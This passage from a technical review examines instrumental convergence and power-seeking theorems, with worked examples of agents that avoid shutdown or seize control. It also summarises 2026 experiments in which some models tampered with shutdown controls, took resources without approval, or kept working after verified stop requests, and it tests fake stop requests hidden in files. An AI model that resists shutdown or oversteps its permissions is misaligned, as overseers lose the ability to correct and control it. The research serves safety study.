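The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. This restores the assumption of optimal choice, which the 2022 theorem had dropped, and excludes satisficers and Boltzmann agents. Tarsney treats expected utility maximisation as an assumption about how the agent pursues its goals, which leaves open what the goals are, and doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimised system must maximise expected utility.

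A random agent gets its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations. The orbit of such a distribution has one member, so "most goals" here simply means a probability above one half.
- It is regular: every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume has a positive probability, so no kind of goal is ruled out in advance.
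- It is almost surely non-uniform: there is no chance that all outcomes have the same utility, since a system like that would have no goals.

Tarsney assumes nothing else, not even that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. When two options are equally good, the agent picks each with equal probability.

Now suppose that one action leads to a tree $X$ and another to a tree $Y$, and that some relation ranks $X$ above $Y$. The relation is weakly instrumentally convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose $X$ as $Y$, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose $X$, and absolutely convergent if it chooses $X$ with probability 1. "Always" covers every distribution that meets the three conditions. The results for four ways of ranking trees by power are:

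| Power relation | $X$ gives more power than $Y$ if | Convergence, according to Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | $X$ offers every lottery that $Y$ offers, and others too | Strict, not absolute (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | every lottery in $Y$ lies in the interior of the set that $X$ offers | Absolute (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some permutation of the outcomes in $Y$ | Weak only (Proposition 3) |
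| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some permutation of the outcomes in $Y$ | Strict, not absolute (Proposition 4) |

### Having more lotteries to choose from

The proof of Proposition 1 starts from the fact that no agent can strictly prefer $Y$ if $X$ offers everything in $Y$. If $X$ also offers a lottery outside $Y$, a hyperplane separates that lottery from those in $Y$, because the lotteries in $Y$ form a closed convex set. This gives a utility function under which the extra lottery is strictly better than everything in $Y$, and small changes to the function don't alter that preference. Regularity then gives positive probability to goals under which the agent strictly prefers $X$. Under all other goals, the agent is indifferent and chooses $X$ or $Y$ with equal probability.

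How ties are broken matters a great deal. In the detour example from the 2021 paper, going north keeps the Lounge and both rooms within reach, while going northeast keeps only the rooms. If these three places are the outcomes and their utilities all differ, a random agent strictly prefers north only when the Lounge is best, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the two directions tie and it tosses a coin, so overall it goes north two times in three. In the 2021 model, a very patient robot went north for only a third of goals, because the extra step on the northern route broke every tie in favor of northeast.

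Counting "Red, late" and "Red, early" as separate outcomes would put the delay back. The two sets of lotteries are then no longer nested, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply. North leads to three of the five outcomes, so a random agent with no tied utilities goes there with probability 3/5. But under symmetry, the two versions of Red are as unrelated as Red and Blue, which poorly describes a robot that merely dislikes waiting.

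Proposition 2 rules out ties between $X$ and $Y$. A lottery lies in the interior of a set if every lottery close enough to it also belongs to the set. Suppose every lottery in $Y$ is in the interior of the set $X$ offers, and take the agent's favourite lottery in $Y$. Since the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, it would prefer a lottery that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. $X$ offers such a lottery, so the agent strictly prefers $X$. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may expand an agent's options in this way by making it somewhat better at whatever it tries to do, though the claim that a resource helps with every possible end is an idealisation.

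Tarsney quotes a warning from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who also studies agents with randomly selected desires, that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. The reply is that Propositions 1 and 2 also concern what an agent would give up for power. Suppose the agent can take $Y$, or accept a probability $p$ of a bad outcome in return for a chance of $X$. If $u(\cdot)$ is the best expected utility available in a tree, and $u_-$ is the utility of the bad outcome, the agent takes the risk whenever

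$$p\;<\;\frac{u(X)-u(Y)}{u(X)-u_-}.$$

Under interiority, the right-hand side is positive for every agent with any preferences, so every such agent will take some risk. Under inclusion, the right-hand side is positive for some of these agents and zero for others.

### Survival and information as forms of power

Tarsney uses inclusion to explain why survival is useful for so many goals. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, the one that results from its doing nothing. An agent that survives can get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually get others as well.

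The argument depends on what counts as an outcome. If the final outcomes record whether the agent is running, sitting still is different from being off. The outcomes available after shutdown are then included in those available to a surviving agent only if that agent can still switch itself off later. Suppose there are three outcomes, Off, Red and Blue, all with different utilities. If the Hall has doors only to the Red and Blue rooms, a random agent chooses the Hall over Off with probability 2/3. If the Hall also has a door to Off, its outcomes include Off and the probability rises to 5/6, because half of the agents that like Off best now go through the Hall to get there.

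Information fits the framework better, because an agent can always ignore an observation and act as it would have without it. A free observation therefore never removes a lottery from the agent's options. In the earlier lamp example, a sign showing the right switch added lotteries to the robot's options and removed none.

Tarsney relates this to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson. Let $f(j,k)$ be what action $j$ contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation turns out to be $k$. An agent that observes before acting can choose separately for each $k$, and

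$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k f(j,k).$$

The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the agent observes. The theorem covers observations that take no resources or time. If getting information does take resources or time, an agent may rationally go without it.

### Power under a permutation

Real choices are rarely nested, because most actions rule out some outcomes. Tarsney therefore allows the outcomes in $Y$ to be permuted before comparing the sets, arguing that a measure of power that is independent of the agent's goals shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues had compared sets of options in the same way.

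Permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee a strict preference, and Tarsney's example shows why. The agent can go up to a single lottery, or go down and choose between two. The entries are chances in twelve:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Down, first lottery | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Down, second lottery | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery reached by going up into one of the two reached by going down, so going down gives more power. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent's choice depends only on which of the other two outcomes it prefers. It goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely.

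The other half of Proposition 3, that permuted inclusion is at least weakly convergent, is false as stated. The following counterexample isn't in Tarsney's paper. Suppose one action leads to lottery A, which gives three outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and another leads to lottery B, which gives the same outcomes probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Moving the last probability in A to the front produces B. Each lottery is a permutation of the other, so permuted inclusion ranks them as equally powerful, and if the claim were true, a random agent would be equally likely to choose either.

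| Outcome worth 1, with the others worth 0 | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Outcome 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Outcome 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

B is better in two cases out of three. If one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1, each comparison reverses and A is better in two out of three. These goals alone don't form a regular distribution, but spreading a tiny amount of probability over all other goals makes it regular and keeps the majorities intact. So a random agent may lean towards A or B, depending on the distribution.

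In the proof, Tarsney claims that an agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its permuted version as the other way round. This holds if the permutation is its own inverse, because the permutation then swaps the two sets. The permutation here sends A to B but B to a third lottery. Turner and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring copies to come from permutations that swap outcomes in pairs. With the same requirement, the weak half of Proposition 3 holds. Proposition 4 also needs it, because a small enough triangle of lotteries around B has a permuted version of A in its interior, yet agents with one worthless outcome still prefer A two times in three.

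With that repair, the proof of Proposition 4 has two cases. If $X$ offers everything in $Y$, the result follows from Proposition 1. If not, let $Y'$ be the permuted version of $Y$ that lies in the interior of what $X$ offers.

1. An agent is as likely to prefer $Y'$ to $Y$ as the reverse. Whenever it likes $Y'$ at least as much as $Y$, it strictly prefers $X$ to both, because $X$ improves on everything in $Y'$.
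2. Some utility functions prefer $Y$ and others prefer $Y'$. Changing one gradually into the other passes through a function that rates $Y$ and $Y'$ equally, and one can choose the endpoints so that this function isn't uniform. It strictly prefers $X$.
3. Functions close to it still prefer $X$, including some that slightly prefer $Y$ to $Y'$. Regularity gives these a positive probability, which takes the probability of choosing $X$ above one half.

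### The meaning of "interior"

Step 2 depends on the interior of a region, which Tarsney defines as the points with some small neighbourhood entirely inside the region. For lotteries, this has to mean a neighbourhood within the set of lotteries, since probabilities must add up to 1. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle whose interior is everything except its edges, and a single edge has no interior.

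An example in the appendix is inconsistent with this definition. To show that permuted interiority isn't absolutely convergent, Tarsney compares a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, each available for certain, with an even lottery over outcomes 3 and 4. The permutation moves the even lottery to the midpoint between outcomes 1 and 2, which the paper describes as the interior of the agent's options. But those options form a line segment, which has no interior in the space of lotteries over four outcomes.

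If "interior" meant relative interior, the example would work but Proposition 4 would be false. The relative interior ignores the directions in which a set has no extent, so for a segment it is everything except the endpoints. Suppose the first lower lottery in the up-and-down example gave 5, 5 and 2 chances in twelve instead of 4, 6 and 2. The permuted upper lottery, 4, 6 and 2, would then lie strictly between the two lower ones, and so in the relative interior of the segment that joins them. The agent would still go up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two choices would still be equally likely.

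So the definition in the main text is the right one, and the appendix needs a different example. Let $Y$ be a lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Let $X$ offer a choice of three lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities of 35, 55 and 10; 30, 65 and 5; and 25, 60 and 15 per cent. Swapping the first two probabilities in $Y$ gives 30, 60 and 10, which lies inside the triangle formed by the three lotteries in $X$ because it is their average. $X$ therefore has more power in the sense of permuted interiority, and a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. But an agent that cares only about getting outcome 1 chooses $Y$, which gives it a 60 per cent chance, while $X$ gives it at most 35.

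### Options that no measure of power can rank

All four relations leave many pairs of trees unranked. Proposition 5 shows that even a weakly convergent relation must leave some pairs unranked.

With three outcomes, the proof compares two trees. In one, the agent eliminates an outcome of its choice and faces an even lottery over the other two. In the other, it raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. The best it can do depends on its utilities:

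| Utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A random agent is almost certain to eliminate under a distribution concentrated near the permutations of (0, 1, 1), and almost certain to raise under one concentrated near the permutations of (1, 0, 0). Both distributions can be symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. Whichever way a complete ranking orders the two trees, one of these distributions contradicts it. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent easy to please and the second hard to please. The first finds most outcomes fine and wants protection from the few bad ones, while the second finds most outcomes poor and wants a better chance of the few good ones.

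With three outcomes, the utilities can be rescaled so that the worst is worth 0, the best 1 and the middle one $m$. Eliminating the worst outcome is then worth $(1+m)/2$ and raising the probability of the best is worth $(3+m)/5$, so the agent eliminates the worst exactly when $m>1/3$. If the utilities are independent and uniform, $m$ is also uniform, and two thirds of agents eliminate the worst outcome. If the middle outcome is usually nearly as bad as the worst, most agents raise the probability of the best instead.

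Any numerical score for power has to rank this pair. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent can give to the set. This score is 0.69 for eliminating and 0.65 for raising. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a score for the power of a human whom an AI system serves. It measures power in bits, so that a person who can fulfil any one of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, and it increases with the person's ability to attain each goal. If each goal is a single outcome and the person chooses perfectly, raising scores higher, because it offers a 3/5 chance of any goal instead of 1/2. Proposition 5 rules out using such a score to predict what agents with unknown goals will do, but it is no objection to giving an AI system the score as its target.

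Which of the two trees has more POWER depends on the distribution of goals. Under independent uniform utilities, the average best value is 5/8 for eliminating and 3/5 for raising. When one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, it is 1/2 for eliminating and 3/5 for raising.

### Absolute power

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, is at least as good as any other position for every agent. Most agents strictly prefer it to most alternatives, but an agent already certain to get its favourite outcome gains nothing from it. It ranks strictly above every other position by inclusion, and by interiority it ranks above any position from which the agent can't rule out any outcome with certainty.

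How much risk an agent would run to get its choice of outcome depends on what it already has. Suppose it has an even lottery over three outcomes, and a failed attempt brings the worst one. On the rescaled utilities, the worst outcome is worth 0, the middle one $m$ and the best 1. The lottery is then worth $(1+m)/3$ and the attempt is worth $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of failure. The agent makes the attempt if $p<(2-m)/3$. Every agent accepts any risk below 1/3, and those that value the middle outcome hardly more than the worst accept almost 2/3. The risk that every agent accepts shrinks as the number of outcomes grows. With 100 equally likely outcomes, an agent that dislikes only one of them refuses any risk above 1 per cent.

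An agent is unlikely to have absolute power in practice, but the conclusion changes little if it can bring about each outcome with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. It then gets within $\varepsilon$ of its best possible utility, and turns down this position only for an alternative worth more than $1-\varepsilon$. For example, an agent that likes Off best will accept shutdown if doing so leads to Off for certain. With ten outcomes and no ties, one random agent in ten accepts shutdown when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

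Tarsney predicts from this that if future AI agents have a good chance at something close to absolute power, most of them will be tempted to seek it unless their prospects are already good or they would lose a lot by trying. If they instead live in a world like the present one, where nobody can aspire to such power and seeking it rules out things like a quiet private life, we may learn little about them from instrumental convergence.

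Absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and won't give way, but Tarsney leaves the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal to future work. Turner and colleagues left open a similar conjecture about resources in 2021.

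### How much the results depend on random goals

Propositions 1 and 2 do not need symmetry. The proof of Proposition 1 uses only regularity, and Proposition 2 holds for each non-uniform utility function separately. For positions that these two relations rank, the prediction therefore holds even if designers choose the goals with care or training heavily favours some goals. An agent that wants exactly what its designers want would also prefer to have more lotteries available, other things being equal. However, Tarsney expects real choices to satisfy these two relations rarely, if ever.

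The permuted relations cover more choices but depend on symmetry. As with the 2023 theorem, the guarantee weakens when some goals are more likely than their permuted versions. If no goal is more than $k$ times as likely as its permuted version, and the permutation swaps outcomes in pairs, the more powerful option is guaranteed a probability of only $1/(1+k)$.

Dropping MDPs and discounted rewards thus removes restrictions on the form of a goal, but the results that rely on permuting goals still assume that an agent is equally likely to have any shuffled version of a given goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes that such shuffled goals are relevant to agents that people train. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems are close to random, and allows that these systems may be predictably averse to seeking power.

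An agent could also be averse to the act of seeking power, whatever its outcome. A utility function over final outcomes can't express this aversion unless the outcomes record the act. Tarsney thinks that allowing for such aversions would leave no goal absolutely convergent, because an agent might dislike any given action strongly enough to refuse it. The weaker forms of convergence might survive if an intrinsic aversion to power were no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it, but training that penalises attempts to gain power is meant to make the aversion more likely.

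## What the theorems predict about real AI systems, 2024–2026

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence begins with what would help an agent and ends with what many agents will probably do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as resources or survival, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
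- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument that AI threatens humanity by seeking power depends on a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established. Money, for example, would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

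The 2021 results on POWER formalize Goal Realization. The results on optimal actions are closer to Goal Pursuit, although they count permuted goals instead of agents. Neither addresses how far an agent would go.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad takes the shutdown result to support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being switched off. That would explain why people couldn't easily stop such an agent, but not why it would have such goals.

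His reading is narrower than the theorem, which covers every permutation of a reward function, dangerous or not. The proof fails if it is restricted to dangerous goals, because swapping two rewards can turn a dangerous goal into a harmless one. But the restricted claim hardly needs a theorem, since an agent that must keep running to achieve its goal has the same reason to stay on as Omohundro's chess robot.

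Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that keeping options open requires taking resources from people. He replies that removing people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent can value options without doing whatever it takes to keep them. The second is that agents seek POWER. He replies that POWER serves whatever goals an agent has, which could include saving the whales.

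The robot can show what is missing. Suppose it can choose Off, Red or Blue freely, and can reach seven more rooms only by seizing control of the building. It likes some of the ten outcomes (worth 1) and is indifferent to the rest (worth 0). The table counts the arrangements of each goal that favour seizing control, favour leaving the building alone, or tie:

| Outcomes it likes | Seizing control always works | Seizing control fails 10% of the time, and the robot is then off |
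|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 seize, 3 leave, 0 tie | 7 seize, 3 leave, 0 tie |
| 2 | 21 seize, 3 leave, 21 tie | 21 seize, 17 leave, 7 tie |
| 3 | 35 seize, 1 leave, 84 tie | 35 seize, 50 leave, 35 tie |
| 5 | 21 seize, 0 leave, 231 tie | 21 seize, 105 leave, 126 tie |

If seizing control always works, the seven rooms contain two copies of the three free outcomes, so the 2022 theorem guarantees a two-to-one majority for seizing control in every row. A small risk of failure removes the copies, and in many cases where the robot was indifferent, it now refuses to seize control. A robot that likes only one outcome still usually takes the risk, but one that likes several usually has no reason to.

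Thorstad's objection therefore holds against the permutation theorems of 2021 to 2023. These theorems can support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only in a model where the agent loses nothing by taking control and can reach more outcomes that way than by leaving people alone. Tarsney's results on absolute power partly address the objection, since they concern how much risk an agent would accept.

### Random desires bias choices without settling them

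In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has randomly chosen desires. Each possible world, a complete way things could turn out, would satisfy her to some degree. These degrees are independent of each other and spread symmetrically around an average that is the same for every world.

Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in any pair, because reflecting all her desires around the average produces an equally likely set of desires and reverses every preference. This symmetry excludes both of Tarsney's cases, agents that are mostly easy to please and agents that are mostly hard to please.

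With three or more acts, biases appear. Suppose the desires also follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $P_A(W)$ be the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$. The expected utility of $A$ then has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

An act's expected utility varies most across Sia's possible desires when the act makes one world certain. Acts whose expected utility varies more are more often the best option, and also more often the worst, so Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If one act has a certain result and two others each divide their chances evenly among four worlds, she picks the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. Gallow also proves that, with $n$ acts, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being chosen, provided that the description of each world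 records what Sia did.

Gallow finds two more biases in sequences of choices. First, Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make her choose $a$. If the strength of her desire for each world is drawn from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. Second, she tends to choose acts that lead to more choices. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four later prizes, she takes today's only if she prefers it to all four, which happens one time in five.

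That last bias is not the same as self-preservation. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so she is more likely to play. The example depends on counting death in each round as a separate world with its own value. If she cares only about whether she ends up alive or dead, she is equally likely to prefer either.

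The biases can also conflict. Suppose shutdown has a certain result, while staying on offers ten plans, each with its chances spread evenly over four worlds of its own. If desires are normally distributed, shutdown is best for about 23 per cent of goals, compared with only 9 per cent if every plan had a certain result. Staying on is still best for more goals, but by about three to one instead of ten to one. No permutation theorem covers this case, because no plan is an exact copy of shutdown with the outcomes relabelled.

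Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, since a bias can make an outcome more likely but still leave it improbable. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

Two other objections from philosophers concern the steps before any such calculation. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. The theorems assume that promoting a goal means raising expected utility or total reward, so they avoid that gap only for agents that fit this account.

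### What a comparison of two plans leaves out

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and a commenter there objected that it should count how many of the best plans begin in the same way instead of comparing two complete plans. For example, the robot with ten rooms off the Hall prefers any given room to Off for half of its random goals, but Off is the best place for only one goal in eleven.

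The commenter's example was an agent that edits a long list of numbers describing the world. One early action, improving its technology, makes every later edit ten times larger. Nothing happens by chance, and the number of available actions stays the same, so neither of the competing biases applies. The commenter expected most random agents to improve their technology first.

Whether they would depends on the assumption, which other commenters attacked, that an agent's desires about different worlds are independent. If each plan leads to its own history and every history has an unrelated value, each plan is equally likely to be best. Improving technology is then no more likely to be the best first action than any other. Improving technology does help an agent that values similar worlds similarly, such as one that wants a number to be close to a distant target.

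The permutation theorems have the same limitation because they weigh a goal and its scrambled versions equally. This can exaggerate the appeal of many near-identical outcomes, as in Dreamland, and hide the usefulness of resources that only make an agent more effective.

Another commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces. Gallow replied to such doubts that random desires were a charitable reading of Bostrom's thesis, and that critics should propose a better distribution.

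### Permuted goals and trained goals

Thorstad's strongest objection to the counting argument concerns agents that learn their values. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in 6 of the 24 permutations of these values, and a crime is best in the other 18, a ratio of three to one. With 96 more crimes available, the ratio would be 99 to one. Nobody would infer that he is likely to commit a crime, because the number of available crimes played no part in forming his values.

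His evidence that AI systems resemble him in this respect is thinner. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give every human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that a model can give such reasons when asked, but not what it would do in the middle of a long task.

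In 2024, Thorstad also objected that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't. This objection applies to the 2021 model, but the 2022 theorem assumes nothing about how an agent thinks. If an agent refuses to harm people under every reward setting, it isn't retargetable towards harm, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The disagreement is then about whether training produces such agents.

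### Three replies

Tarsney argues that if most goals would lead an agent to seek power, and its developers can't easily verify its goals, they shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that it won't seek power. He doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure whether alignment will be difficult.

This reply uses the count of permuted goals only as a prior, which evidence can revise. Suppose the prior odds are nine to one that a new system would avoid shutdown, and its developers want to be 99 per cent sure that it would accept. They need evidence 891 times as likely if the system would accept shutdown as if it would avoid it. Starting from even odds, they would need evidence 99 times as likely. Thorstad can answer that the old lady's case shows how poor a prior the count can be. The reply is strongest where training gives little evidence about the agent's goal,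 which is the situation the 2023 theorem is meant to describe.

Turner and Tadepalli expect good training to be retargetable by design. Thorstad calls this a conjecture that goes well beyond their formal results. Even if it is true, developers who can direct a system toward any behaviour can also direct it to accept shutdown. The fact that most reward settings produce a behaviour predicts what developers will get only if they choose settings blindly or can't tell which setting produces the behaviour they want.

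**Some incentives can be derived without assuming a distribution over goals.** In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark considers an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in having people correct it. If the goal takes time to achieve and people can revoke it at any moment, then making revocation less likely raises the goal's expected achievement. This argument avoids Gallow's question about how to distribute desires. But Clark concedes that it establishes an incentive and not a prediction, and the incentive might lead the agent to persuade its overseers or make itself indispensable instead of harming them. The argument also doesn't cover goals that need no further running time, such as shutting down.

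The objections don't apply equally to every theorem. The last column refers to inclusion and interiority, the two of Tarsney's results that don't rely on permuting goals. Few real choices meet their conditions.

| Objection | 2021, optimal policies | 2022, retargetable procedures | 2023, goals that fit training | 2025, inclusion and interiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is too simple | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies in part, since its goal must be a reward function | Applies in part, since it must maximise expected utility |
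| Developers don't choose at random | Applies to rewards | Applies to training settings | Applies to learned goals | Doesn't apply |
| Dreamland outweighs the alternatives | Applies | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Similar outcomes should have similar values | Applies | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Avoiding shutdown isn't taking control | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies in part, since agents accept some risk for power |

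### Measuring shutdown avoidance in trained models

Early evidence came from questionnaires. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased stated preferences for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 study has a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

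Later experiments recorded what agents do. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks at a computer terminal, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must finish some analyses before its virtual machine goes offline, and it can either ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it can take cloud credits from a different team without approval. Each task has eight versions, which differ in details such as monitoring, the stakes, whether the rules permit the shortcut, and whether the official route works.

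The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results fit agents that sometimes break a rule to finish a task better than agents that value survival or resources in general. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that an earlier shutdown test found high rates of sabotage, much of which a follow-up attributed to ambiguous instructions.

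In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of shutdown alone. They inserted a request to stop into recorded agent sessions and observed how a model responded. The sessions came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

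Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Some models refused or delayed even after the check confirmed the request, including in 60.8 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat.

In a smaller run without signatures, most models complied less often. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task, where the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench:

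| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

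Much of what looks like resistance may be caution about where a request came from. In the main test on Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent of failures included a statement that the request seemed suspicious. Other models kept working to finish the task. When a warning about its token budget told Kimi K3 to stop at once, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sets of sessions, models complied most reliably when told that the task had been cancelled, which removes the reason to continue.

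### Do these results bear on a claim about most goals?

The theorems fix an environment and vary the goal, whereas these experiments give an agent a task and vary the circumstances. The 3.6 per cent non-compliance rate is a share of responses from seven models, so it cannot confirm or refute a claim about most goals in an orbit.

In the main test, all seven models complied with shutdown most of the time, which is evidence against treating a trained model's goal as a random draw. If all goals in an orbit were equally likely, the 2023 theorem implies that each model would have at least a one-half chance of avoiding shutdown, given at least one suitable swap and ignoring ties. If the seven goals were also drawn independently, the chance that all seven models would accept shutdown would be at most 1 in 128.

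The obvious explanation is that developers train models to follow their operators' instructions, so a request to stop is not a new situation in the theorem's sense. Good behaviour when asked to stop is therefore weaker evidence about how models behave in situations unlike their training. The stakes were also low, so the experiments are much more relevant to Goal Pursuit than to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

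The 2022 theorem is easier to test, because its parameter could be the instructions in a prompt. An experimenter could describe the Pac-Man outcomes to a model, assign the payoffs 10, 5 and 0 in all six ways, and count how often the model lets the ghost catch the player. A model that maximised the stated payoffs would do this in two of the six cases. Replacing the ghost with a real request to shut down would test whether the model's training to comply overrides the payoffs. If it does, the model isn't retargetable by prompt, and the theorem doesn't imply that it will avoid shutdown under most payoff assignments.

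## Searching small environments for counterexamples

The 2021 and 2022 theorems apply to every goal in an environment, and in a small environment a computer can check every goal. This makes it easy to test a proposed extension before trying to prove it. A program would list every environment with a given number of states, choose a start state and two sets of options in each, discard the cases that don't meet the extension's assumptions, and look for a goal whose orbit violates the conclusion.

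### Listing the environments

In a deterministic environment with $n$ states and two actions, each of the $2n$ state-action pairs leads to one of $n$ states, so there are $n^{2n}$ environments. Many of them differ only in the names of their states. The names can't matter here because an orbit already contains every way of assigning the rewards to states.

Two entries in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, count the environments left after merging equivalent ones. *Number of nonisomorphic binary n-state automata* merges environments that differ only in state names. *Number of nonisomorphic binary n-state automata without output under input permutations* also merges those that differ by swapping the two actions in every state at once. Action names are arbitrary within each state too, so we can go further and treat each state as offering an unordered pair of next states. This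 gives $\left(n(n+1)/2\right)^n$ environments, and merging those that differ only in state names gives the numbers in the last column.

| States | All environments | After renaming states | After also swapping actions everywhere | After swapping actions state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 129 | 74 | 44 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,836 | 1,474 | 475 |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 83,061 | 41,876 | 6,874 |
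| 6 | 2,176,782,336 | 3,076,386 | 1,540,696 | 126,750 |

The search must also try each state as the start, which multiplies the work by at most $n$. The robot's original environment and the detour past the Lounge both have five states and two actions, so a new program should rediscover their known failures. The four-state counterexample to the 2023 shutdown theorem requires a state whose reward comes only once. If one state is terminal in this sense, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ ways to connect the other three.

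### Checking every goal in one environment

Each environment has infinitely many reward functions, but at a fixed discount rate only finitely many cases differ. The value of a course is its visit distribution multiplied by the rewards, so course $i$ beats course $j$ when

$$(\mathbf f_i-\mathbf f_j)\cdot\mathbf r>0.$$

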